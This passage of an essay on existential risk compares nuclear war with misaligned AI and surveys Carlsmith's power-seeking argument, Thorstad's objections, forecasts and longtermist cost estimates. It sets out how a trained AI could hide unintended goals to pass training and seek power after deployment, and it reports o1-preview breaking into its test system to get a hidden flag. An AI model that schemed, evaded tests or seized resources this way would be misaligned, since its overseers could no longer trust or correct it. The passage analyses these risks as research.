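The famine would lead to extinction only if something else killed the last billion or so people. Possible causes include fallout, damage to the ozone layer, epidemics, further wars over food, and the loss of the skills and equipment that modern farming depends on. None of these is likely to reach every habitable island and valley. In a 2020 essay on whether the collapse of civilization would lead directly to extinction, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered cases in which 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people die. She thought extinction unlikely even in the last case, which would leave some 800,000 people in scattered groups.

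Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers both extinction and a collapse without recovery. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the hundred years were 5 percent, his estimate would imply that humanity has about a 1 in 50 chance of not recovering from such a war, or 1 in 200 if the chance of war were 20 percent. Someone who gives war a 5 percent chance and recovery an even chance should put the risk at 2.5 percent, which is 25 times Ord's estimate.

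### How much depends on recovery

Alexandrie and Eden, whose work on population appeared in the last section, propose a way to measure this. In Alexandrie and Eden (2023), *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, an earlier version of their chapter, they define the long-term value ratio of a catastrophe. Roughly, it is the percentage of future lives lost divided by the percentage of current lives lost:

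| Event | Current lives lost | Future lives lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| War that kills 99%, full recovery | 99% | almost 0% | almost 0 |
| War that kills 99%, no recovery | 99% | 99% | 1 |

The third column shows Parfit's verdict. If humanity recovers fully, moving from peace to the war that kills 99 percent of people eliminates almost none of the future, and moving from that war to extinction eliminates almost all of it. If the population never recovers, the first step eliminates 99 percent of future lives and the second eliminates 1 percent. In that case, the first step is the greater loss even for someone who counts every future life in full, which is the answer Parfit expected most people to give.

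Nobody knows which of these would happen, but the verdict doesn't require certainty. Suppose the survivors either recover fully or not at all. The second difference is then larger in expectation if the chance of full recovery is above about 50 percent. At 90 percent, the war eliminates 9.9 percent of future lives in expectation, and extinction eliminates the other 90.1 percent, about nine times as much. One needs to be fairly confident that people would rebuild to call the second difference "very much greater".

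The share of future lives lost also depends on how long recovery takes and how long the species would otherwise have lasted. If the population stays at 1 percent of its old level for 10,000 years and then returns to normal, a species that would have lasted a million years loses about 1 percent of its future lives, while one that would have lasted 20,000 years loses almost half. If every century were as dangerous as Ord thinks this one is, an existential catastrophe would usually happen before a ten-century recovery was complete.

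Recovery therefore lowers the ratio below 1. The ratio rises above 1 if the first loss makes the population shrink further, so that losing 10 percent of current lives leads to the loss of more than 10 percent of future ones. The authors' summary of the chapter in Tremlett reverses these two results. This must be a slip, because it contradicts the definition in the same passage, and the working paper gives the inequality correctly. A later forum summary of the published chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, also gives it correctly. The person who posted that summary had an AI model write it, and Alexandrie skimmed it.

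Alexandrie and Eden use the ratio to compare the value of spending money on different threats, not to measure how bad an event is. A catastrophe that kills 10 percent of people, with no recovery, has the same ratio as extinction but destroys a tenth as much. They assume that policymakers care only about people alive now and already spend wisely by that standard, moving money between threats until the last dollar spent on each saves the same number of current lives.

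Suppose, then, that spending another billion dollars on either threat would save 8,000 of today's 8 billion people in expectation. The money would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in a million, or the probability of a war that kills 10 percent of people by 1 in 100,000. If the population never recovered from such a war, the future would be a tenth smaller, so either use of the money would save the same share of future lives in expectation. If the population recovered and the war cost only 1 percent of future lives, spending the money on preventing extinction would save ten times as many future lives.

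The argument is weakest in its assumption about policymakers. A government has strong reasons to prevent a war on its own territory but much weaker ones to pay for protection that benefits the whole world. If governments neglect the risk of extinction even by their own standards, the cheapest ways of reducing it are still available, and money spent on them does more good than the ratio implies.

The forum summary also objects that, in practice, nobody can buy protection against only those wars that kill exactly 35 percent of people. A better hotline between Moscow and Washington makes both small and large wars less likely, so its value is an average over wars of every size. This averaging narrows the differences between threats but doesn't reverse their order.

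### Would the population grow back?

Alexandrie and Eden's three models differ in what determines how many children people have. In the first, the determining factor is social norms about family size. If half the population dies and the survivors want families of the same size as before, then until the norms change, the population stays half as large as it would otherwise have been. In this model, the ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.

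The second is named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that natural resources limit population. When many people die, each survivor has more land and a higher income, and so can afford more children. The population then grows until it reaches the old limit.

The third model, which the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro developed in the late 1980s, is the standard one for modern economies. It contains two opposing effects. Survivors of a plague inherit more machines and buildings each, so they are richer and can afford more children. But their wages are also higher, so they give up more income when they spend time raising children. With standard parameter values, the first effect is stronger when fewer than about 13 percent of people die, and the population partly recovers. Above that, the second is stronger and the loss grows. The ratio is highest for a catastrophe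 that kills about 35 percent, at just under 2.4 according to the forum summary. The population would then end up more than 80 percent smaller. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into these numbers, and take them only to show that a ratio above 1 is possible.

A nuclear war destroys capital (buildings, machines and other produced wealth) as well as people. In their own example, a war kills half the population and destroys half the capital. Because people and capital fall by the same proportion, family sizes don't change, the population stays at half what it would have been without the war, and the ratio is again 1.

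This example treats land as if people could replace it with more capital. If land limits the population, a war that burns cities but leaves most fields usable gives each survivor more land, and the Malthusian model predicts recovery once the soot has cleared. Only permanent damage to farmland would keep the population limit lower.

The historical evidence on whether humanity would rebound is mixed. After the Black Death, the largest proportional loss of population in European history, ordinary people's living standards seem to have risen, as the Malthusian model predicts, and Europe's population passed its old level after well over a century. Since the industrial revolution, however, fertility has fallen as incomes have risen, contrary to the model. Many rich and middle-income countries now have too few births to maintain their populations. The forum post *irrecoverable collapse* draws on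 these findings, and on the chapter by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in the same Oxford collection, to argue that nobody should assume a rebound.

If a war destroyed industry, the Malthusian model might fit the survivors better than it fits people in rich countries today. Many would be farmers with little access to contraception, and their children would work from an early age, as in Europe in 1400. But survivors in Australia or Argentina might keep much of their industry, along with modern ideas about family size.

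Even very slow growth would be enough for the population to recover. If a war left 80 million people, 1 percent of today's population, and their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, they would reach 8 billion in about 460 years. At 0.1 percent a year it would take about 4,600 years, still a small part of a million-year future. But if births stayed below replacement, the survivors would gradually die out, and the war would have led to extinction. Humanity would also die out eventually without a war if its fertility stayed below replacement for good.

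A permanent loss also requires that nothing else ever limits the population. If humanity would eventually grow until it ran short of land or energy, with or without the war, the gap between the two populations would close, and the only loss would be the lives missing in the meantime. Alexandrie and Eden mention that such limits could return if groups that have many children become a larger share of humanity, or if AI speeds up growth until energy or land runs short. They cite research that disputes the first possibility.

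One of Alexandrie and Eden's own calculations shows how heavily they rely on the assumption that today's patterns last. They imagine a charity that spends $5,000 on bednets to save a life and adds $40,000 of capital, about one person's share of the world's wealth, so that the economy grows in proportion to the population. At that rate, $100 would save 0.0022 of a life. If the population then stayed larger by the same proportion for ever, and if 10²⁴ people were still to come, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, the $100 would produce about 275 billion future lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for spending the same money on preventing engineered pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden say that nobody should take the figure literally, since the Becker-Barro model would have to hold indefinitely. The same doubt applies to a permanent loss from nuclear war, because a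 pattern of family size observed over the last two centuries is weak evidence about the next ten thousand years.

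## What could misaligned AI do to the human future?

A misaligned AI might actively work against humanity's recovery from a catastrophe. The survivors of a nuclear war would face cold, hunger and ruined cities, but no such opposition. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people containing it, while an AI system with its own goals could be trying to do both.

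Carlsmith wrote his study for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, and published a shorter version in 2025 as a chapter of the Oxford collection edited by Greaves and colleagues. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat power-seeking as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. The other starts from the idea that human-level AI would improve itself until it far exceeded human abilities. Carlsmith's power-seeking argument doesn't depend on such a sudden leap, or on a single system taking over the world.

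### The argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power. He makes six claims about what will happen by 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The short names for the claims come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by Thorstad (2026), who thinks Carlsmith's argument fails.

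| Premise | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives | They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Power-Seeking | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
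| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. AI has improved so quickly since then that Possibility now looks much more than 65 percent likely. Raising it to 95 percent and keeping the other probabilities the same gives about 7.5 percent.

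Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking both draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to win an election both need money and allies, and both need to stay alive. An AI system with almost any long-term goal would likewise have a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Developers can try to give it better goals, limit what it can do, or restrict where they use it. But the limits also make it less useful, and developers don't understand well what happens inside the systems they build.

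By Carlsmith's estimates, disempowerment is less likely than not. People might notice the first serious failures and correct them. But a company that expects a rival to release a similar system has a reason to release its own before it is safe.

The simpler thought behind all this is that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, largely because humans are cleverer, so humans should hesitate before building something cleverer than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. People can also shape the AI systems they make, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out.

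### How training could produce a deceptive system

Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its answers and actions score better, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The score may be a poor measure of what they want. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, a program scored well when it saw few dry tomatoes, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

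A program can learn the wrong goal even when it is trained on a good score. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue keys as a goal. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales discuss it in *Deceit and Power*, their chapter of the 2025 collection, and point out that a system with misaligned goals may have an incentive to hide them.

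Ngo had already described how this might happen, with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). The process has roughly five steps:

1. Training leaves a system with a far-reaching goal that its developers didn't intend.
2. The system learns enough about its situation to know that it is in training.
3. It works out that high scores will protect its goal and bring it more influence later, so it behaves as its developers want.
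4. Training reinforces whatever produced the good behaviour, including the unintended goal.
5. Once people are using the system and it expects to succeed, it starts to seek power directly.

Ordinary tests would struggle to catch such a system, because it would give the same answers as an honest one.

Carlsmith calls systems like this schemers. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he estimated a chance of about 25 percent that standard methods would produce one when used to train a goal-directed system sophisticated enough to scheme. One of his reasons is that many more goals could lead a system to score well by scheming than by honest means. To do well honestly, a system needs one of the few goals close to what its developers reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal that power would help it achieve.

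Counting possible goals does little to predict which one an AI will have unless training is about as likely to produce one as another. Most possible strings of words are ungrammatical, but language models still write grammatically because bad grammar lowers their scores in training. A successful schemer scores as well as an honest system, so training has no equally direct way to remove scheming.

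### Would an AI system seek that much power?

Thorstad doesn't deny that power is useful. He thinks the argument runs together three claims:

- Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it.
- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument needs something like the last claim, but most of its defenders argue only for the weaker ones. Very few people who want a pay rise also want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

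Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. To threaten humanity, a system would have to place far too little value on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much value on something else that it outweighed this concern. Thorstad thinks the known examples of misalignment fall well short of this, and many of them involve very simple programs.

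In a classic worry about AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such systems no longer take instructions too literally, but weak evidence against scheming, because a schemer would also understand morality and would give the same reply.

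His criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning value to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can settle in any of three places. Of all the ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes, only a quarter make shutting down the best, so in most cases the agent would rather stay on.

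Thorstad replaces shutdown with a harmless dream world that the agent can never leave. If the dream world contains twelve places to settle, all devoted to counting sheep, then one of them comes out best in four fifths of the possible rankings of the outcomes. By the same reasoning, most agents would put themselves to sleep forever. A defender could reply that a clever agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, but would then be conceding that the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what agents will do. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, yet Thorstad would help her, and not by luck. The theorem is about values shuffled at random, which isn't how anyone trains an AI system.

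These objections weaken Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, but not Possibility or Incentives. Thorstad also asks for slightly more than Carlsmith needs. Thorstad wants a reason to think that a wide range of agents would go to catastrophic lengths, but Carlsmith claims only that some of the systems in use would seek power and that their efforts would add up. Thousands of systems running companies, ministries and armies could each keep a little more control than anyone intended, without any of them aiming to rule the world.

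Suppose Thorstad is largely right, and Alignment Difficulty should be 10 percent instead of 40, and Power-Seeking 25 percent instead of 65. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the total is about 0.5 percent. That is a tenth of Carlsmith's original estimate, but still five times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Refuting an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false, and a risk of this kind can matter even when its probability is far too low for anyone to prove or disprove.

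A 2024 test offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI gave its model o1-preview a hacking exercise that required breaking into a program and retrieving hidden text. The program failed to start, so the exercise was impossible as planned. The model found a way into the system running the test and got the text from there. In its system card for o1, a safety report published that September, OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it showed key elements of instrumental convergence and power-seeking, because the model had gathered more resources when it couldn't otherwise reach its goal. Still, the model was pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, though by unplanned means. Getting into one more computer to finish an exercise is also very different from seeking lasting power over people.

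### How likely is a catastrophe?

Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are answering different questions. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, asking them about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe through AI takeover, according to the newsletter Future Matters.

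| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | The same, by 2070 | about 5%, later over 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts on AI, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
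| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |

The tournament and survey figures are medians, and some individual estimates are much higher. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites an estimate of over 95 percent from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The survey answers were not very stable. When AI Impacts asked some of the researchers specifically about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI, the median rose to 10 percent. One way for AI to cause a catastrophe can't be more likely than all the ways combined, so the wording probably had a large effect. The people who answered may also have been more worried about AI, or more interested in it, than those who didn't.

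The tournament is more useful for comparing the two threats, because the same people considered both under the same definitions. They also considered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the last column specialize in the threat concerned.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills over a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |
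| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. The experts also thought AI was between five and six times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. These ratios are much smaller than Ord's hundredfold difference, partly because his figure for AI includes takeovers that leave people alive, which the tournament didn't count as extinction. The Lancet Commission took its figures from this tournament, so its judgement on AI adds no independent evidence.

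The tournament's participants also greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimate less than their estimates about elections. But the speed of progress bears mainly on Possibility. People could be badly wrong about speed and still be right that AI systems won't try to take over, or that humans would stop them. When the Institute reviewed the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no clear link between people's accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

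More discussion might not bring the estimates much closer together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and human coders checked a sample. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. However, podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and people who agree that extinction is unacceptable may still disagree about what would count as extinction.

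### What would be left afterwards?

Carlsmith's argument ends with humans losing power, which need not kill them. Killing everyone would be much harder. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, considered whether AI could do so with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They could not describe a case in which AI would definitely cause extinction, but could not rule it out either. They thought that to cause extinction, an AI system would need to aim for it, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep running without human maintenance.

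An AI system that killed the people who run its power stations and chip factories would soon stop working, unless it had found some other way to run them. So a competent AI that wiped out humanity would probably leave an AI civilization behind. This might not happen if the system miscalculated, or if people did the killing. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and how easily people could then make dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. If people used that power to destroy themselves, the machines might stop working soon afterwards.

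That leaves three outcomes to compare:

- Humans die out, and no AI civilization follows.
- Humans die out, and AI systems carry on.
- Humans survive, but AI systems permanently control the world.

If nothing follows, the long-term loss is much the same as after extinction by nuclear war. The other two outcomes may leave enormous numbers of minds. Torres cites longtermist estimates that the Milky Way could support 10⁴⁵ digital people per century, living in simulations on planet-sized computers. Sagan's 500 trillion future people amount to only five billion per century. The larger figure assumes extraordinary engineering and a decision to use it to create people, so it is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast. But none of the engineering requires humans to be in charge, so AI systems that took over could use the same stars, although their computers might hold only one mind, or none.

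If humans survived, their lives might be anything from miserable to pleasant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a future in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because machines do everything better. Adam Bales distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment and argues that many fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Losing influence over the economy, for example, is different from losing any say in whether one's children live. Carlsmith's 95 percent for Catastrophe therefore seems a little high, unless he means complete and permanent disempowerment. Even then, someone who cares only about how well people live could regard a comfortable captivity as far better than the aftermath of a nuclear war, though someone who cares about what humanity could have achieved might consider the two about equally bad.

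### Would AI lives count, and would they be good?

On the total view, a galaxy full of computers has value only if some of them are moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake. Many philosophers think this requires consciousness, or at least the ability to have good and bad experiences. Computers could be conscious if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, but if it depends on something particular to living cells, a computer could be more intelligent than any human and still feel nothing. Nobody has a test that settles which is true, and a computer's intelligence alone wouldn't show that it is conscious. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the image of a Disneyland without children to describe a technologically advanced society with no one in it to benefit.

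Carlsmith thinks sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might warrant moral concern, and that this calls for grave caution in how people develop them. The same possibility makes an AI takeover harder to evaluate. Even if a misaligned system wasn't cruel, it might not care about the minds it created. If it wanted workers, it would build whatever worked best, which might include minds that suffer. Grey and Segerie describe trillions of artificial minds doing computational labour in terrible conditions, and simulations of evolution in which the simulated animals really feel pain. But an AI system that could redesign itself would have no obvious reason to keep painful states that didn't benefit it. And if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, a system that had taken over the world would have a high level of wellbeing.

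Suppose, for illustration, that an AI civilization would be as populous as the human future it replaced, but has only a 40 percent chance of containing moral patients, whose lives would be half as good as human ones. On the total view, it would in expectation preserve 20 percent of the value that would be lost if the world were left empty. If each of those lives instead contained half as much misery as a human life contains happiness, the result would be minus 20 percent, which is worse than an empty world. So on the total view, extinction by AI could be better or worse than extinction by nuclear war, depending on whether the AIs would be moral patients and how good their lives would be.

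### Would AI successors make up for the loss of humanity?

Some longtermists define humanity broadly enough that it could include AI systems. In a passage that Torres quotes, Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". In 2013, Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres points out that on Bostrom's definition, an AI system could kill all eight billion people without causing human extinction, and that the same is true on Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the system counted as our descendant and had at least comparable moral status. Two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction may therefore want quite different things.

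A few writers have openly argued for replacing humanity. In a 2017 article, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that a generation has a strong moral reason to leave a much better world to those who follow if it can do so by sacrificing comparatively little. People may one day be able to create artificial beings who have whatever traits we choose and live much happier lives than ours. If so, he concludes, we should arrange for our species to end so that these beings can have the planet's resources. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has argued on other grounds that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

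Even if Sutton is right that the succession is inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Shiller's argument is more serious, but it doesn't support a takeover by misaligned AI. It applies only if people choose what the new beings are like and the harm to those already alive is small. In a violent takeover, nobody would have chosen what the new beings are like, and everyone alive might die.

Some philosophers hold what Torres calls an equivalence view, on which human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. On that view, killing eight billion people would be equally bad whether or not happy AI successors followed. Other philosophers think extinction also involves further losses, and AI successors might make up for some of these but not others. They could finish the scientific projects that humans had begun, but they would be much less likely to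 continue the friendships, jokes and family celebrations that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler lists among the things people want to last. And if humanity is valuable partly because it can act for moral reasons, AI systems that had just exterminated it would be poor replacements.

Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on us, and says he doesn't assume it is always good for humans to keep power. People who remain in control could still decide, in a hundred years or ten thousand, to hand power to AI systems that they had good reason to think were conscious, happy and decent.

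## How much is a small reduction in the risk worth?

A government or donor can at most make nuclear war or a catastrophe from misaligned AI a little less likely, and could spend the same money on something else. Greaves and MacAskill compare such spending with malaria bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. They know of few more effective ways to help people now. Their comparison uses the total view, so the value of a small reduction in risk depends heavily on how many future lives could be lost.

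### How many lives are at stake?

Humanity has survived natural dangers for over 200,000 years, which suggests that it would last at least another 87,000 on average if nature were the only threat. A typical mammal species lasts between half a million and six million years. Parfit's billion years is far longer than either figure.

Greaves and MacAskill need the expected number of future people, and long futures affect this average much more than short ones do. Suppose someone expects ten billion people a century for a million years, or 10¹⁴ in all. If she then decides that humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying out tomorrow, her expected number only halves. If she instead gives a 1 percent chance to a trillion people a century for 100 million years, her expected number becomes about a hundred times larger.

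They use three estimates:

| Estimate | Expected future lives | Beliefs that would give this number |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | Ten billion people a century for a million years, all on Earth |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | A 1 in a billion chance of settling the Solar System, with 10²⁷ lives in all |
| Main | 10²⁴ | A 1 in 1,000 chance of the same |

They regard 10²⁴ as the least anyone could reasonably expect, because science has found no obstacle to settling space or building conscious computers, so it would be overconfident to put the chance of either near zero. This shows that a huge future is possible, but it is weaker evidence that our descendants would want one or would survive long enough to build it.

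The restricted estimate requires neither space travel nor conscious machines, but people can reach it in very different ways. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) get an expected 10¹⁴ future people from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, at ten billion people a century. Someone who reasons this way may think humanity will probably die out soon, whereas the person in the table expects it to last a million years.

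### What $100 buys

The AI example in Greaves and MacAskill goes as follows:

1. There is a 0.1 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next hundred years.
2. A billion dollars of well-chosen spending would prevent one in a hundred of these catastrophes. That lowers the chance by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.
3. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers the chance by 1 in a trillion.
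4. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, each $100 saves 100 lives in expectation.

That is 4,000 times as many as bednets save. On the main estimate, the same $100 saves a trillion lives.

They give two other examples. In the first, $250 billion spent on health systems removes a hundredth of the risk of extinction from a pandemic, which they put at 1 in 22,000 over the century. In the second, $1.2 billion pays to find any remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across.

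| Lives saved per $100 | Restricted | Low | Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Health systems, against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets, counting only near-term effects | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, the pandemic and asteroid examples both do worse than bednets. The pandemic example does only slightly worse, and the result depends on where the nets go. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, estimated in *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* that averting a death cost $3,000 to $8,000 as of December 2023, depending on the place. That is 0.033 to 0.0125 lives saved per $100.

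Greaves and MacAskill don't work through an example for nuclear war. But Ord's estimate for nuclear war is 0.1 percent, the same as their cautious figure for AI, so if a billion dollars could remove a hundredth of the nuclear risk, the result would again be 100 lives per $100. It is less clear that money could do this, since the people who control nuclear arsenals already have enough money.

### Which numbers has anyone measured?

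The bednet figure has the best evidence behind it, because researchers can count how many children die with and without nets, but it still includes some judgement. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to avert 67,000 deaths (*Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)*, 2026). That is about $4,100 per death, close to the figure Greaves and MacAskill used. The money will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell judged that people would have received half of them anyway (*Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*).

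For asteroids, astronomers have counted the objects and NASA knows what its survey cost. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid would have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that early warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. The pandemic example has a weaker basis because published estimates of the risk range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50.

The AI example has the largest margin over bednets and the least evidence. Its 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe is cautious, since most surveyed researchers give much higher figures, as the previous section described. Nobody has measured how much of that risk a billion dollars would remove. Greaves and MacAskill judge it to be 1 percent and say there is no hard quantitative evidence. On the restricted estimate, the AI example would only match bednets if a billion dollars removed 0.00025 percent of the risk.

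A factor of 4,000 may not leave enough room for error, because estimates in this field can be wrong by more than that, even for asteroids, the threat that scientists understand best. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley cite a 2007 calculation in which a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids halves the risk of extinction from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that saves 0.25 lives per $100. The table above gives 0.00003 for finding asteroids, which is about 8,000 times lower, although the two sources share two authors and assume the same number of future lives. Deflecting asteroids is a different project from finding them, but most of the gap comes from the assumed danger, which is 15,000 times higher in the 2007 calculation.

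*A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes this way of deciding. It draws on an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that distinguishes sequence thinking from cluster thinking. Sequence thinking multiplies a chain of best guesses and accepts the result. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several angles and limits how much any one of them can count. Suppose a donor can pay either for malaria medicine in Nigeria or for legal scholars to draft a model treaty on conflict in space. The scholars have little influence and no record of success, but a sequence thinker may still choose them, because a large enough number of future people makes up for any weakness elsewhere in the chain.

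This is a good reason to distrust extreme results. Someone who compares many uncertain estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high. But we can't tell from this how far to lower the estimate, and the post itself supports work on existential risk that has good evidence behind it.

Even if the AI example is right, it applies only to the next billion dollars in a neglected field. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation that focused on AI safety was spending under $30 million a year on it. They are unsure whether their conclusion would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue more generally that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, well short of the expansive form that many longtermists have in mind.

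### What if every century is dangerous?

Preventing extinction this century saves 10¹⁴ lives only if humanity survives for about 10,000 more centuries. This requires an average risk of roughly 0.01 percent a century, whereas Ord puts this century's risk at 1 in 6. Many people who most want to reduce existential risk believe both that it is very high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that these beliefs are in tension.

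He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v. In every century humanity has the same chance, r, of dying out, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. This century is then worth (1 − r)v in expectation, the next (1 − r)²v, and so on. The whole series adds up to

v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only 4v, or the value of four centuries, if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999v if the risk is 0.1 percent.

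Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth v, and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The value of the reduction does not depend on r. When r is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 10 is worth as much as cutting it from 2 percent to 1. Even removing it completely is worth only one extra century.

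Pessimism about risk lowers the value of a reduction more if we measure the reduction in percentage points. Taking 0.1 percentage points off this century's risk is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2 percent, but only 0.005v if it is 20 percent.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a risk of extinction works like a discount rate, making everything later count for less. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but extinction would kill their children too. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take the danger more seriously become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. They think this helps explain why humanity spends so little on prevention.

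Thorstad then tries to rescue the high value of reducing risk by changing the model. Suppose that r is 20 percent and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, which is worth 0.1v in the simple model:

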